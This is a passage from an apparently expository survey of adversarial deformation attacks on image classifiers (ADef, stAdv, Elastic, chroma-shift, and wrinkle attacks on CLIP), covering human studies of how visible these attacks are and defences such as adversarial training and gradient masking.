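On the seven-pixel row from the previous section, the margin is 0.05. The three middle pixels have arrows of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.15 pointing right, and the others have none. The squares add up to 0.135, so ADef shifts the middle reading points right by 0.056, 0.111 and 0.056 pixels. This reduces the margin to exactly zero, a tie. Enlarging the field by 10 per cent reduces it to −0.005, and the label changes.

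A field computed in this way can be ragged, so ADef smooths it. The program blurs the arrows with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each arrow by a weighted average of the arrows around it. It then blurs the result a second time and rescales it. If S stands for the blurring and α = S d for the arrows after one blur, the smoothed field is

τ = m S α / Σ_q |α(q)|².

This field still solves the equation. Because the filter is symmetric, summing the products of d and Sα gives the same total as summing the products of Sd and α, which is Σ|α|². On the seven-pixel row, a filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ produces shifts of 0.071, 0.095 and 0.071 for the middle pixels, 0.029 for their outer neighbours and 0.005 at the two ends. The margin is again zero. The outer pixels now move too, but their values stay the same because they lie in flat areas. The largest shift is smaller than before because the least-squares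 rule minimises the sum of the squares, not the maximum.

A real network is not linear, so the first field rarely moves the image exactly onto the boundary between two labels. ADef deforms the image, computes new arrows for the deformed image and repeats until the label changes. If the search ends on the boundary, ADef enlarges the total field by 10 per cent for photographs and 20 per cent for digits. For digits, it computes a field for each of the nine wrong labels at every step and uses the one whose largest shift is smallest. For photographs, which have a thousand categories, it tries only the label that the network ranks second.

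Alaifari and colleagues apply the three-pixel limit for a successful attack only after the search, to the sum of the fields from all the steps.

### Results on digits and photographs

Alaifari and colleagues attacked two small convolutional networks they had trained on MNIST and two existing networks for ImageNet photographs, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. In the table, success is measured as a share of the images the network classified correctly before the attack. The last two columns are averages over the successful attacks.

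| Network | Accuracy before attack | Attack success | Average δ (pixels) | Average largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 98.99% | 99.85% | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| MNIST-B | 98.91% | 99.51% | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| Inception-v3 | 77.56% | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.204 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.97% | 99.78% | 0.56 | 0.188 |

The attack reduced the accuracy of both photograph classifiers, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101, to less than 1 per cent, usually in about four steps. The largest pixel change in each image averaged 26 times the common noise limit of 2/255 for Inception-v3 and 24 times for ResNet-101. The photographs were also easier to attack than the digits, in that they needed smaller shifts relative to their width. A shift of 0.6 pixels is 0.2 per cent of the width of a 299-pixel photograph, whereas 1.2 pixels is more than 4 per cent of the width of an MNIST digit.

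The displacement an attack needs depends on the label it targets. Alaifari and colleagues took one handwritten 9 and searched for a field for each of the other nine digits. Making the network classify the image as a 4 took a δ of 0.57 pixels, and making it classify the image as a 7 took 1.15. The digits 0, 1, 6 and 8 all needed more than two pixels, with the 1 highest at 2.53. An attacker who accepts any wrong label can use the field with the smallest δ, so success rates for such attacks are not comparable with those for attacks that must produce a chosen label.

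### The price of smoothness

Wider filters give smoother fields but make the attack harder. Alaifari and colleagues repeated the Inception-v3 experiment with five filter widths, measured as the Gaussian's standard deviation in pixels. A width of zero means no smoothing.

| Filter width | Attack success | Average δ (pixels) | Average largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.12% | 0.53 | 0.163 |
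| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 | 0.257 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 | 0.313 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 | 0.369 |

Smoothing can require larger displacements because it cancels neighbouring vectors that point in opposite directions. This shrinks the sum in the denominator of the formula for the smoothed field, so the remaining vectors must be longer to close the same margin. No such cancellation occurred in the seven-pixel row because all its vectors point the same way. The steady rise in δ would be expected if the sensitivities of Inception-v3 often change direction within a few pixels.

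The attack failed on a third of the photographs, but some of these may still have smooth adversarial fields. The limit stayed at three pixels for every filter, which Alaifari and colleagues consider rather conservative for smooth fields on large images. At the widest filter, for example, their attack on a picture of a recreational vehicle counts as a failure because it exceeded the limit. The program also tried only one rival label per step, and another label might have worked. The averages in the table, by contrast, make the images look easier to attack than they are, because they leave out the images on which the attack failed, including those that needed more than three pixels.

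### How stAdv searches for a field

Xiao and colleagues don't solve an equation at each step. They write down a single quantity that is small when a field is both effective and smooth, and leave the minimisation to a standard optimizer called L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope itself is changing. The quantity is

(score gap) + 0.05 × Σ_p Σ_q |τ(p) − τ(q)|,

where p runs over all pixels and q over the four neighbours of p.

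The score gap is the highest score of any other label minus the score of the attacker's target label. Once the target label has the highest score, the program counts the gap as zero, and the optimizer can then lower the objective only by making the field smoother. The second term is a total-variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring shifts. The factor 0.05 sets the relative weight of the two terms.

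A translation has zero penalty, while the chessboard field from the first section has a penalty of about 302 on an MNIST image. The optimizer would select that field over the undeformed image only if it closed a score gap larger than about 302. But moving a single pixel by one pixel width while the others stay still adds a penalty of only 0.4. Because the penalty is summed over the whole image, it stays small when a field has only a few abrupt jumps.

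This may explain why, in the experiments in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), attacks of this kind tended to shuffle pixels within small regions instead of bending whole shapes, whatever the weight on the penalty. Such a field has a low total penalty but a high smoothness bound γ, since γ depends on the worst pair of neighbours.

On undefended networks, stAdv almost always succeeded. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99.95, 99.98 and 100 per cent on three MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the rates were 99.56 per cent for a small residual network and 98.84 per cent for one with about a hundred times as many parameters. These attacks had to produce a chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. Xiao and colleagues also show successful examples on larger photographs, but Alaifari and colleagues were the first to report success rates for deformations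 on ImageNet.

The largest shifts lie near the edges of objects, as expected from the chain-rule formula. On a 0 that the network classified as a 2, they follow the outline of the digit. Neighbouring shifts are mostly similar, but their direction sometimes changes along the edge. Xiao and colleagues also deformed a photograph of a mountain bike in three ways, so that a network classified it as a goldfish, a Maltese dog and a tabby cat respectively. Although the picture contained other objects, nearly 90 per cent of the displacement fell on the bicycle each time. The three fields covered much the same area but differed in the direction of the shifts.

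It is less clear how far stAdv moved the pixels, because Xiao and colleagues give no unit for their shifts. The root mean square shift over all pixels is 0.00021 for the larger photographs, 0.0028 for CIFAR-10 and 0.052 for MNIST. The unit is unlikely to be pixels, because a shift of 0.00021 pixels changes even a black-and-white edge by only a twentieth of one brightness step. If the unit is the width of the image, the shifts are about 0.06, 0.09 and 1.5 pixels, which is much more plausible given the results of ADef.

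### What each method limits

Neither ADef nor stAdv has a hard limit on γ. An ADef attack must stay within three pixels to count as a success, whereas a stAdv attack only has to change the label. Their success rates of around 99 per cent therefore measure slightly different things.

Later versions put hard limits on the size of the displacements. The one in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* drops the smoothness penalty and searches among all fields up to a given size. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) rebuilt stAdv as an attack called Elastic. It optimizes a rough field in which neither coordinate of any shift may exceed a limit ε, then smooths the field with a Gaussian filter about three pixels wide and applies it to the image.

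Elastic limits the rough shifts to ε before smoothing them. Each smoothed shift is a weighted average of rough shifts, so it can't exceed ε either. The averages at two neighbouring pixels use nearly the same weights, and for a filter of this width they can differ by at most about 0.27ε. If ε is one pixel, γ is therefore at most about 0.27. This makes Elastic the closest of these attacks to the sets of fields that Ruoss and colleagues certify, although those sets also contain fields that such blurring can't produce.

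### One field for many images

An attacker who computes a new field for every image needs time and access to each one. A universal attack avoids this by preparing one change in advance and applying it to every image. Researchers had already found universal pixel noise when Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) looked for universal displacement fields in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*. It isn't obvious that such fields should exist, because a displacement works by shifting the edges in a picture, and those edges differ from image to image.

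Zhang and colleagues trained a second neural network, a generator, to produce the attack. The generator turns random numbers into one displacement field and one pattern of pixel noise. During training, the program applies the field and the noise to many images and adjusts the generator so that the target network makes more mistakes. For ImageNet, they trained the generator on 10,000 images and tested the finished attack on 50,000 others.

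The published tables give success rates for noise alone and for noise combined with a field. Rates for a field alone appear only as shades in a heat map. With noise up to 0.04, adding a field raised success on four ImageNet networks by 1.4 to 7.2 percentage points, from rates that were already between 90.6 and 97.1 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 5.3 points for one network and about one point for two others. Noise accounted for most of the success of these combined attacks, but the CIFAR-10 heat map shows success rising as the limit on the field is relaxed, so the field has some effect of its own.

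Zhang and colleagues limit the root mean square difference between neighbouring shifts, taken over the whole image, to 0.1. They treat this as a limit on every pair of neighbours, but a few pairs can differ by much more if the others differ by less. They chose 0.1 because larger values visibly bent straight lines in some images, although other images still looked unchanged.

### Moving only the colours

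People notice distortions in brightness more easily than in colour, and image and video compression has long exploited this. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to displacement. The method converts the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, deforms only the colour channels, and recombines all three. Outlines stay in place, while colours spill slightly across them. The method uses no smoothness penalty.

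An unrestricted version of the colour attack fooled a network on 98.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 97.3 per cent for a reimplementation of stAdv. On larger photographs from a 2017 competition, where the attack had to produce a chosen label, it succeeded on 96.1 per cent and stAdv on 98.8 per cent. A second version, which keeps the horizontal and vertical parts of every shift below one pixel, succeeded on 88.8 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images and 86.8 per cent of the photographs. The unrestricted version changed the images less than half as much as stAdv did, as measured by LPIPS, a learned measure of image difference. On both collections, its average LPIPS score was 0.009, compared with 0.021 for stAdv.

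Aydin and colleagues left pictures with little colour out of these rates, excluding 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 97 of the 1,000 photographs. The attack cannot change a purely grey picture, because its colour channels are uniform. Even if every excluded image had resisted, the unrestricted version would still have fooled the network on about 84 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 87 per cent of the photographs. These networks therefore depend on where colours lie, even when every outline is intact.

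### Transformers and image-text models

ADef and stAdv became known for fooling convolutional networks. Vision transformers instead cut the image into square patches and compare the patches with one another, so they might be either more or less robust to small shifts than convolutional networks.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran ADef on one vision transformer and four convolutional networks. The transformer kept an accuracy of 12.4 per cent, and the convolutional networks kept between 10.8 and 11.8 per cent. A difference of about one point could easily be chance, because their attack tests generally used 1,000 images, so it is safer to say that ADef defeated both types about equally often. Shao and colleagues instead see the result as agreeing with their tests on pixel noise, where transformers were clearly more robust. All five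 networks kept far more accuracy than those Alaifari and colleagues attacked, which kept less than 1 per cent. Shao and colleagues used the default settings and do not explain this difference.

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) tested simpler movements, rotations combined with translations. It tried every combination of 31 rotations up to 30 degrees and 81 translations up to 16 pixels in each direction on each image, and counted the attack as successful if the network misclassified any of the 2,511 results. Transformers and convolutional networks were both susceptible. Transformers with patches 16 pixels wide did no worse than comparable convolutional networks, but those with larger patches tended to do worse. Movements this large are easy to see, so the experiment provides little evidence about imperceptible fields.

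Image-text models are a more recent target. The best-known family, CLIP, learns to match pictures with captions, and classifies a picture by finding the closest of several sentences such as "a photo of a dog". In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) attacked four CLIP models with deformations that imitate wrinkled paper or cloth. Their program combines ripples of three sizes into an imaginary surface, shifts each pixel according to the surface's slope at that point, and shades the picture to match. The attack is black-box, meaning that it uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. A genetic algorithm keeps the wrinkle settings that work best, varies them and tries again, up to 350 times per image.

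On 300 photographs of everyday objects, the accuracy of the four models fell from 93–98 per cent to 42–66 per cent. The same altered images also misled models that write captions and answer questions. One of these models, LLaVA-1.5, answered 68 per cent of questions correctly on the original images and 45 per cent on the altered ones.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from displacement, because the attack also shades the picture heavily, leaving only 40 to 80 per cent of its brightness at the lowest points of the imaginary surface. A rival attack that only adds shadows lowered accuracy to between 79 and 95 per cent, which suggests that darkening is not the whole explanation, but its shadows formed a different pattern. The changes are also perceptible. When Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate how natural the pictures looked, the average rating fell from 3.65 for the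 originals to between 2.29 and 2.72 for the altered versions.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, come closer to the original stAdv by searching for free displacement fields against three CLIP-style models, with a smoothness term and a limit on the field. They report how well a program detects the deformed images, but not how often the deformation changed the label. Neither of these 2026 studies gives a success rate for small deformations without shading on an image-text model. The near-perfect success rates of 2018 were measured on convolutional networks of that period, and applying them to the models now in wide use would be a guess.

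### What a successful search establishes

A successful search proves that, for that image and that network, a field of the stated size can make the network give the wrong answer. Anyone with the network can check this by running it once on the deformed image, regardless of how the program found the field. Xiao and colleagues justify giving the attacker full access by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

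A success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of images that have a permitted adversarial field. ADef's rate of 67.54 per cent with the widest filter means that at least that share of the correctly classified photographs can be attacked in this way. Alaifari and colleagues deformed each photograph after scaling and cropping it to the form the network receives, so their fields might not fool the network if someone deformed the original file and the software then resized it.

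White-box experiments cannot measure how often a deformation would change a label by chance. Alaifari and colleagues consider such deformations very unlikely to occur in practice, but think they matter because a malicious attacker could use them.

The difference is large for the 200-row image from the previous section, which had a margin of 1.2. Shifting each row by 0.01 pixels in the worst direction changed the score by 0.006 per row, just enough to bring the margin to zero. If each row instead moves left or right at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total change is 0.006 × √200, or about 0.085. The label would change only if the total were 14 times as large, which practically never happens. The shifts would have to grow to about 0.14 pixels before random movement had roughly a one in six chance of changing the label.

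Movement in the real world is not random in this sense, though. A camera that drifts slightly moves every row the same way, and because all 200 rows in the example have the same sensitivities, a drift in the wrong direction produces the full effect. If the sensitivities differed from row to row, the same drift might do almost nothing. An estimate of the everyday risk has to start from the movements that cameras and image software produce, which a program that follows the gradient does not sample.

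## Experiments on what human viewers notice

People usually miss an adversarial deformation when they glance briefly at a photograph, but they notice many such deformations when they have time to compare the deformed picture with the original.

Alaifari and colleagues did not test whether viewers notice their deformations. They call the deformations almost imperceptible and print examples for readers to judge. The average displacement on photographs is about 0.6 pixels, but the printed examples range at least from 0.06 to 2.8 pixels. Some of the deformed digits also take on features of the wrong class, such as a 4 that bends towards a 9.

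### Choosing the more realistic picture

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on 93 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They deformed 600 photographs, each 299 pixels wide, and showed each one beside its original for two seconds. The pictures then disappeared, and viewers had unlimited time to say which had looked more realistic. Each person judged at most 50 pairs. Across 2,740 answers, viewers chose the deformed picture 47.01 per cent of the time, with a margin of 1.96 points, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the deformation made no difference.

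The paper does not define the margin, but 2,740 independent answers would give a 95 per cent interval of about plus or minus 1.9 points. If that is what the margin means, viewers did slightly better than chance. They would get the same result if they recognised the original in 6 per cent of trials and guessed in the rest.

The question was about realism, and two pictures can differ visibly while looking equally real. A photograph moved ten pixels to the left would score close to 50 per cent even if every viewer saw the shift. *The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff* (Mahncke, Eicke-Kanani and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a pilot with random displacement fields. Participants who had to say which of two pictures was distorted could sometimes see a difference, they reported, without knowing which picture was the original, so the main experiment used another task.

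Two seconds is also little time to compare details, and all the deformations came from a single attack. For these photographs, Xiao and colleagues tried smoothness weights from 0.0005 to 0.05 to find the smallest deformation that would still fool the network. A less careful attacker might produce more visible deformations. The study did not include digits or the 32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10. On digits, the typical shift was about 250 times as large in the paper's own unit, and the claim that people barely notice it is based on the researchers' inspection.

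### Asking whether two pictures differ

Aydin and colleagues gave 77 participants unlimited time to say whether the right-hand picture in each pair was the same as the left-hand one or a slightly distorted version. The ten photographs used came from the same 2017 competition as the pictures in the stAdv study. Participants answered "the same" for 87.01 per cent of identical pairs, 77.53 per cent of pairs in which only the colours had moved, and 50.51 per cent of pairs with a stAdv image.

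Viewers called even identical pairs "distorted" 13 per cent of the time. If viewers who see no difference in the other pairs also call them distorted that often, then viewers actually noticed the stAdv deformation in about 42 per cent of cases and the colour deformation in about 11 per cent. These estimates come from only ten photographs and a reimplementation of stAdv that may not deform images exactly as the original program does. The paper reports 1,860 answers, but 77 people judging 30 pairs each would give 2,310.

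*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reports a larger study that varied the strength of the attack. It collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of photographs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. Viewers, again on Mechanical Turk, saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other picture for a second, then said whether the two were the same. They called 4.1 per cent of identical pairs different. For stAdv images, they called 8 per cent of pairs different at the lowest strength, 17 per cent at the middle one and 37 per cent at the highest. Corrected for wrong answers on identical pairs, these shares are about 4, 13 and 34 per cent.

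Pixel noise with ℓ∞ limits of 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps out of 255 gave 7, 11 and 39 per cent in the same test. The strongest deformations were therefore about as visible as noise of 8/255. The paper gives the stAdv limits as 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 without a unit, so the size of the deformations in pixels cannot be determined. Laidlaw and colleagues also aimed each attack at a network trained to resist it, and fooling such a network may require different deformation fields than fooling an ordinary one.

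"Imperceptible" is thus a fair description of the weakest deformations when seen briefly, but it is too strong for stAdv images that a viewer can study next to the original. Many real viewers never see the original, so asking whether an image looks realistic is closer to the situation an attacker cares about.

### How far a picture can move before people notice

Vision scientists measure visibility by making a change larger until people begin to detect it. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, did this for shifts, rotations and enlargements of ImageNet photographs. An observer sees the original and the altered picture and picks the altered one. Someone who sees no difference will still be right half the time by guessing. The threshold is the size of change at which observers are right 75 per cent of the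 time, as they would be if they saw the change in half the trials and guessed in the others.

| Movement | Threshold for photographs | Older threshold for artificial patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.23° ± 0.10° of visual angle | 0.024° |
| Rotation | 3.6° ± 1.5° | 3° |
| Enlargement | 3% ± 2% | 3% |

Visual angle is the angle that a distance on the screen spans at the viewer's eye. From 57 centimetres away, one centimetre spans about one degree, so the threshold for shifting a photograph is about 2.3 millimetres. The older threshold is a tenth of this. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute the gap to hyperacuity, the eye's ability to detect extremely small misalignments under favourable conditions. Their own experiment did not try to create those conditions. More recent measurements with small striped patches gave thresholds of 0.12° for shifts and 2.7° for rotations.

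Some of these thresholds correspond to surprisingly large displacements. Rotating a photograph 224 pixels wide by 3.6 degrees moves its corners by about 9.9 pixels, and enlarging it by 3 per cent moves them by about 4.6. Both exceed the three-pixel limit that Alaifari and colleagues set for a successful attack. But both displacement fields are very smooth. The shifts of neighbouring pixels differ by at most 0.063 pixels per coordinate in the rotation and 0.03 in the enlargement.

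### Smoothness and image content

Experiments with wavy distortions show more directly how much smoothness matters. In *Detection of chromatic and luminance distortions in natural scenes*, Jennings, Wang and colleagues rippled photographs horizontally and vertically with sine waves of six wavelengths. Five observers saw two pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose the distorted one. The amplitude they needed to detect the distortion was almost exactly proportional to the wavelength, so ripples half as long were visible at about half the amplitude. Jennings and colleagues conclude that detection depends mainly on how quickly the distortion changes across the picture.

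For a ripple that moves pixels by up to A over a wavelength L, the steepest change in displacement is 2πA/L. Neighbouring shifts therefore differ by at most about 0.1 pixels both in a half-pixel ripple with a wavelength of 30 pixels and in a two-pixel ripple with a wavelength of 120. Judged by the smoothness bound γ, the two ripples should be about equally visible, although δ differs by a factor of four.

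This rule has limits at both ends. A translation has no slope, yet people notice one of 0.23° when they can compare it with the original. At the other end, the experiment did not test ripples shorter than about 24 screen pixels, though adversarial fields can change direction within a few pixels.

Observers spotted ripples equally well when the undistorted picture showed a different scene, so they did not need the original for comparison. Jennings and colleagues take this to mean that people have a built-in sense of how a natural scene should look. An attacker therefore can't assume that a visible ripple will go unnoticed just because viewers don't have the original.

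The same experiments give some support to attacks that move only the colours. Two observers who saw colour and brightness separately needed larger distortions to notice a ripple in the colours than in the brightness. This agrees with the higher share of "same" answers for Aydin and colleagues' colour attack.

How easily viewers notice a deformation also depends on what the picture shows. Bex (2010), in *(In) Sensitivity to spatial distortion in natural scenes*, warped one quarter of a grey photograph and asked observers to find it, which they could do even in pictures they had never seen. According to Jennings and colleagues, his observers were most sensitive to warping in regions with edges, and their sensitivity depended on the scene's contrast and the distortion's distance from the centre of gaze. Adversarial fields concentrate their largest shifts at edges too, so the places most useful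 to the attacker are also places where viewers are good at seeing distortion, although a dense clutter of edges makes detection harder.

Mahncke and colleagues measured the effects of smoothness and content together, using random fields instead of ripples. Viewers looked straight ahead while three pictures appeared one after another 6.4 degrees to the right. Two were identical, and viewers had to identify the third. In data from 26 participants, the displacement viewers needed to detect a change rose with every increase in the field's coarseness, the size of the patches that move together. It was also higher for pictures dominated by texture, such as a surface or material, than for scenes with clear objects. Mahncke and colleagues expect the trend with coarseness to reverse for very fine fields, since the eye cannot resolve them. The measured thresholds apply to peripheral vision, and people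 looking directly at the pictures would probably detect smaller displacements.

### What one pixel means on a digit and on a photograph

A rotation of 3.6 degrees moves the corners of a 224-pixel photograph by 9.9 pixels but those of a 28-pixel digit by only 1.2. Display size and viewing distance also affect how many pixels a noticeable shift covers. Suppose a screen has pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide and the viewer sits 57 centimetres away. The photograph is then 5.6 centimetres wide, and the 0.23° threshold for a shift corresponds to about nine of its pixels. If the digit is enlarged to the same width, each of its pixels is two millimetres wide, and the threshold is a little more than one pixel. Halving the viewing distance halves both pixel thresholds.

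ADef's average displacement was 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on digits and 0.56 pixels on photographs of this size. In this example, the digits move by about the threshold for noticing a shift, and the photographs by about a sixteenth of it. The comparison is rough, because an adversarial field moves neighbouring parts by different amounts and can be visible as bending where an equally large translation would not be. Even so, it suggests that results from photographs are of little use for judging whether people notice deformed digits. The two Mechanical Turk studies could not control the viewing distance or the size of the pictures on participants' screens, so their percentages are averages over different conditions.

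### Measures that predict what people see

Ordinary pixel distance is a poor predictor of how visible different kinds of image change are. In 2007, Frederick Kingdom and two co-workers compared changes with the same ℓ2 distance from the original image. According to Jennings and colleagues, the observers in that study were less sensitive to familiar changes such as translation than to added noise.

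A learned perceptual distance replaces pixel values with the internal responses of a neural network. For LPIPS, a program feeds both images through an image classifier, records the responses of several layers, and scales them so that no layer dominates because of its size. If φ(x) is the resulting list of numbers, the distance between the original and the deformed image is

d(x, x^τ) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x^τ)‖₂.

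Laidlaw and colleagues compared this distance with their viewers' answers. With AlexNet as the network, the correlation between the average distance for an attack and the share of pairs that viewers called different was 0.94. Even an untrained network did better than ℓ2 distance. This supports using LPIPS to compare deformations with noise and colour changes. That comparison is impossible with δ because noise has no displacement. But the correlation is between averages for whole groups of images, so it does not show that LPIPS can predict whether a person will notice a particular deformation.

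LPIPS does much worse on simple movements. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues used a public collection of distorted pictures rated by viewers to put six measures on a common scale, and found the level on that scale at which people begin to see a distortion. They calculated how far a photograph has to move before each measure reaches that level. The table gives the results for ImageNet photographs. DISTS and PIM are two other learned distances.

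| | Shift | Rotation | Enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.23° | 3.6° | 3% |
| Pixel distance | 0.036° | 0.19° | 0.8% |
| LPIPS | 0.05° | 0.15° | 0.9% |
| DISTS | 0.13° | 0.11° | 0.8% |
| PIM | 0.15° | 0.2° | 0.9% |

All four measures greatly overestimate how visible a rotation is. LPIPS reaches the threshold for a noticeable change at 0.15°, while people notice a rotation only when it is about 24 times as large. For shifts, DISTS and PIM are closer to the human value, which falls within their wide margins of error. A limit on LPIPS would therefore rule out many smooth deformations of photographs that people would not notice. On MNIST digits, LPIPS instead underestimates how visible enlargement is, reaching the threshold only at 20 per cent. None of the six measures matched people on every type of movement and every collection of images.

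The displacement measures δ and γ have a different weakness. They do not account for the image's content, although viewers respond to it. None of these studies compares δ, γ and LPIPS on the same adversarial deformations.

Mahncke and colleagues made the closest comparison, using their random fields, but did not include LPIPS. Squared pixel error was the same for smooth and ragged fields of equal strength, although people found the smooth ones harder to see. FovVideoVDP, a detailed model of early human vision, rated the smoother fields as more visible, the opposite of what people reported. Of the measures computed from the images, the best predictor was a set of statistics that vision scientists had developed to synthesise textures. A model that used the strength and smoothness of each field, and adjusted for each picture and participant, predicted people's answers even better.

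## Experiments on defences, and what attack tests cannot show

Training a classifier to resist pixel noise can make it harder to fool with deformations, but the measured benefit ranges from large to almost none. Much of this variation comes from which attack is used in the test. Several defences that looked strong failed when someone searched for adversarial deformations in a different way.

### Training on attacked images

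The most common defence is adversarial training. The program attacks each training image using the network in its current state, then adjusts the network to classify the attacked image correctly. It looks for network parameters θ that make the sum

Σ_i max over x′ in C(x_i) of loss(θ, x′, y_i)

as small as possible. C(x_i) is the set of permitted changes to image x_i, y_i is the correct label, and the loss is high when the network is wrong. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack stands in for it. For pixel noise, the usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and, after each step, pulls the noise back within its limit.

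Alaifari and colleagues trained new copies of their two MNIST networks, some on PGD noise with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and others on images deformed by ADef. They then attacked each network with both PGD and ADef.

| Network | Trained on | PGD success | ADef success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | noise | 5.81% | 6.67% |
| MNIST-A | deformations | 100% | 54.16% |
| MNIST-B | noise | 5.84% | 20.35% |
| MNIST-B | deformations | 100% | 45.07% |

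ADef fooled both networks on more than 99 per cent of images when they had no adversarial training. Training on noise protected them against deformations better than training on deformations did, and the networks trained on deformations had no resistance to noise. Alaifari and colleagues want to see similar tests on ImageNet before drawing a firm conclusion.

ADef may simply produce poor training images. It stops as soon as the label changes, so the network sees images that are barely on the wrong side of the boundary, whereas PGD makes the loss as high as it can within the limit. Results for Elastic, an attack that also uses its full permitted range, fit this explanation. Kang and colleagues trained networks on Elastic deformations of photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. They scored each network by adding up its accuracy at six attack strengths and dividing by the best accuracies that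 adversarial training had achieved at those strengths:

score = 100 × Σ_k accuracy(ε_k) / Σ_k best accuracy(ε_k).

Networks trained with Elastic limits of 2, 4 and 8 pixels scored 68, 81 and 91 against Elastic, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 25. They also scored between 31 and 37 against ℓ∞ noise, compared with 7 for a normally trained network. So training on deformations can make networks more robust to deformations, and can also help a little against noise.

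### Why stAdv gave a different answer

Xiao and colleagues found much less protection from noise training. They tested three versions of it on three MNIST networks, with a noise limit of 0.3, and on two CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 8/255. stAdv still succeeded on 28 to 50 per cent of MNIST images and 30 to 49 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Two noise attacks succeeded on at most 9 per cent of MNIST images and 5 to 23 per cent of CIFAR-10 images.

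Part of the difference between the two papers comes from the networks, since the design of networks this small can matter as much as the choice of attack. One of the MNIST networks in the stAdv study has the same layers as MNIST-B. After PGD training, stAdv fooled it on 28.13 per cent of images, not far above ADef's 20.35 per cent on MNIST-B. stAdv fooled the other two networks in its study on 48 and 50 per cent of images, while ADef fooled MNIST-A on only 6.67 per cent.

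The attacks also differed in their constraints, target labels and optimizers. ADef had a three-pixel limit but could produce any wrong label, while stAdv had only a smoothness penalty but had to produce a chosen label. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

In a more recent test on CIFAR-10, training on noise gave almost no protection against stAdv. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, used a version of the attack that has a fixed limit and accepts any wrong label. Accuracy fell from 85.53 to 6.34 per cent for a network trained on ℓ∞ noise up to 8/255, and from 91.17 to 2.08 per cent for one trained on ℓ2 noise. The attack therefore changed the label of about 93 per cent of the images the first network had classified correctly, and about 98 per cent of those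 the second had.

The limit in this test was 0.05, with no unit given. Dai and colleagues attribute it to the stAdv paper, but in that paper 0.05 is the weight of the smoothness penalty, not a limit on the shifts. The deformations may therefore be larger than those in the original experiments, which would explain some of the gap.

### When gradient searches fail

Rotations and translations can be used to check how well an attack searches. Three numbers describe any combination of them, so a program can try a grid that covers the whole range. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) did this for rotations up to 30 degrees and translations up to about a tenth of the image's width. Viewers would easily notice many of these movements. The grid had 31 rotations, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions, or 775 combinations. The paper compared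 this grid search with a 200-step gradient search and with picking the worst of ten random movements. The table gives the accuracy that remained after each attack.

| Network | No attack | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, noise-trained | 98.65% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
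| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 80.21% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |

Ten random guesses beat the gradient search on every network. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. The plots for MNIST had fewer of these peaks but had large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction to follow.

The grid also shows that noise training made the MNIST network more vulnerable to translation. Under translations alone, the ordinary network kept 89.80 per cent accuracy, while the noise-trained network kept 34.13 per cent.

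Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found a mechanism in noise-trained MNIST networks that may explain some of the misleading gradient results. The first layer learns filters that ignore a pixel until its value exceeds the noise limit ε. Their output is

max(0, a(x − ε)),

where x is the pixel's value and a is a positive number. With ε = 0.3, a black pixel can brighten to 0.3 without any effect. At a black-and-white edge, this cancels the effect on that pixel of any shift up to 0.3 pixels, which is real protection against small deformations.

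But the same filter also keeps a gradient search from finding larger deformations. A half-pixel shift would raise the black pixel to 0.5 and get past the filter, but the classifier's sensitivity to that pixel is initially zero. ADef multiplies this sensitivity by the slope of the image, so the product is zero and gives no direction in which to move the pixel. Researchers call this gradient masking. ADef's low success rates come from using a gradient method on the kind of network where gradients are least reliable. How much masking contributed to those rates is uncertain, because Tramèr and Boneh demonstrated it for ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise, not for displacement fields.

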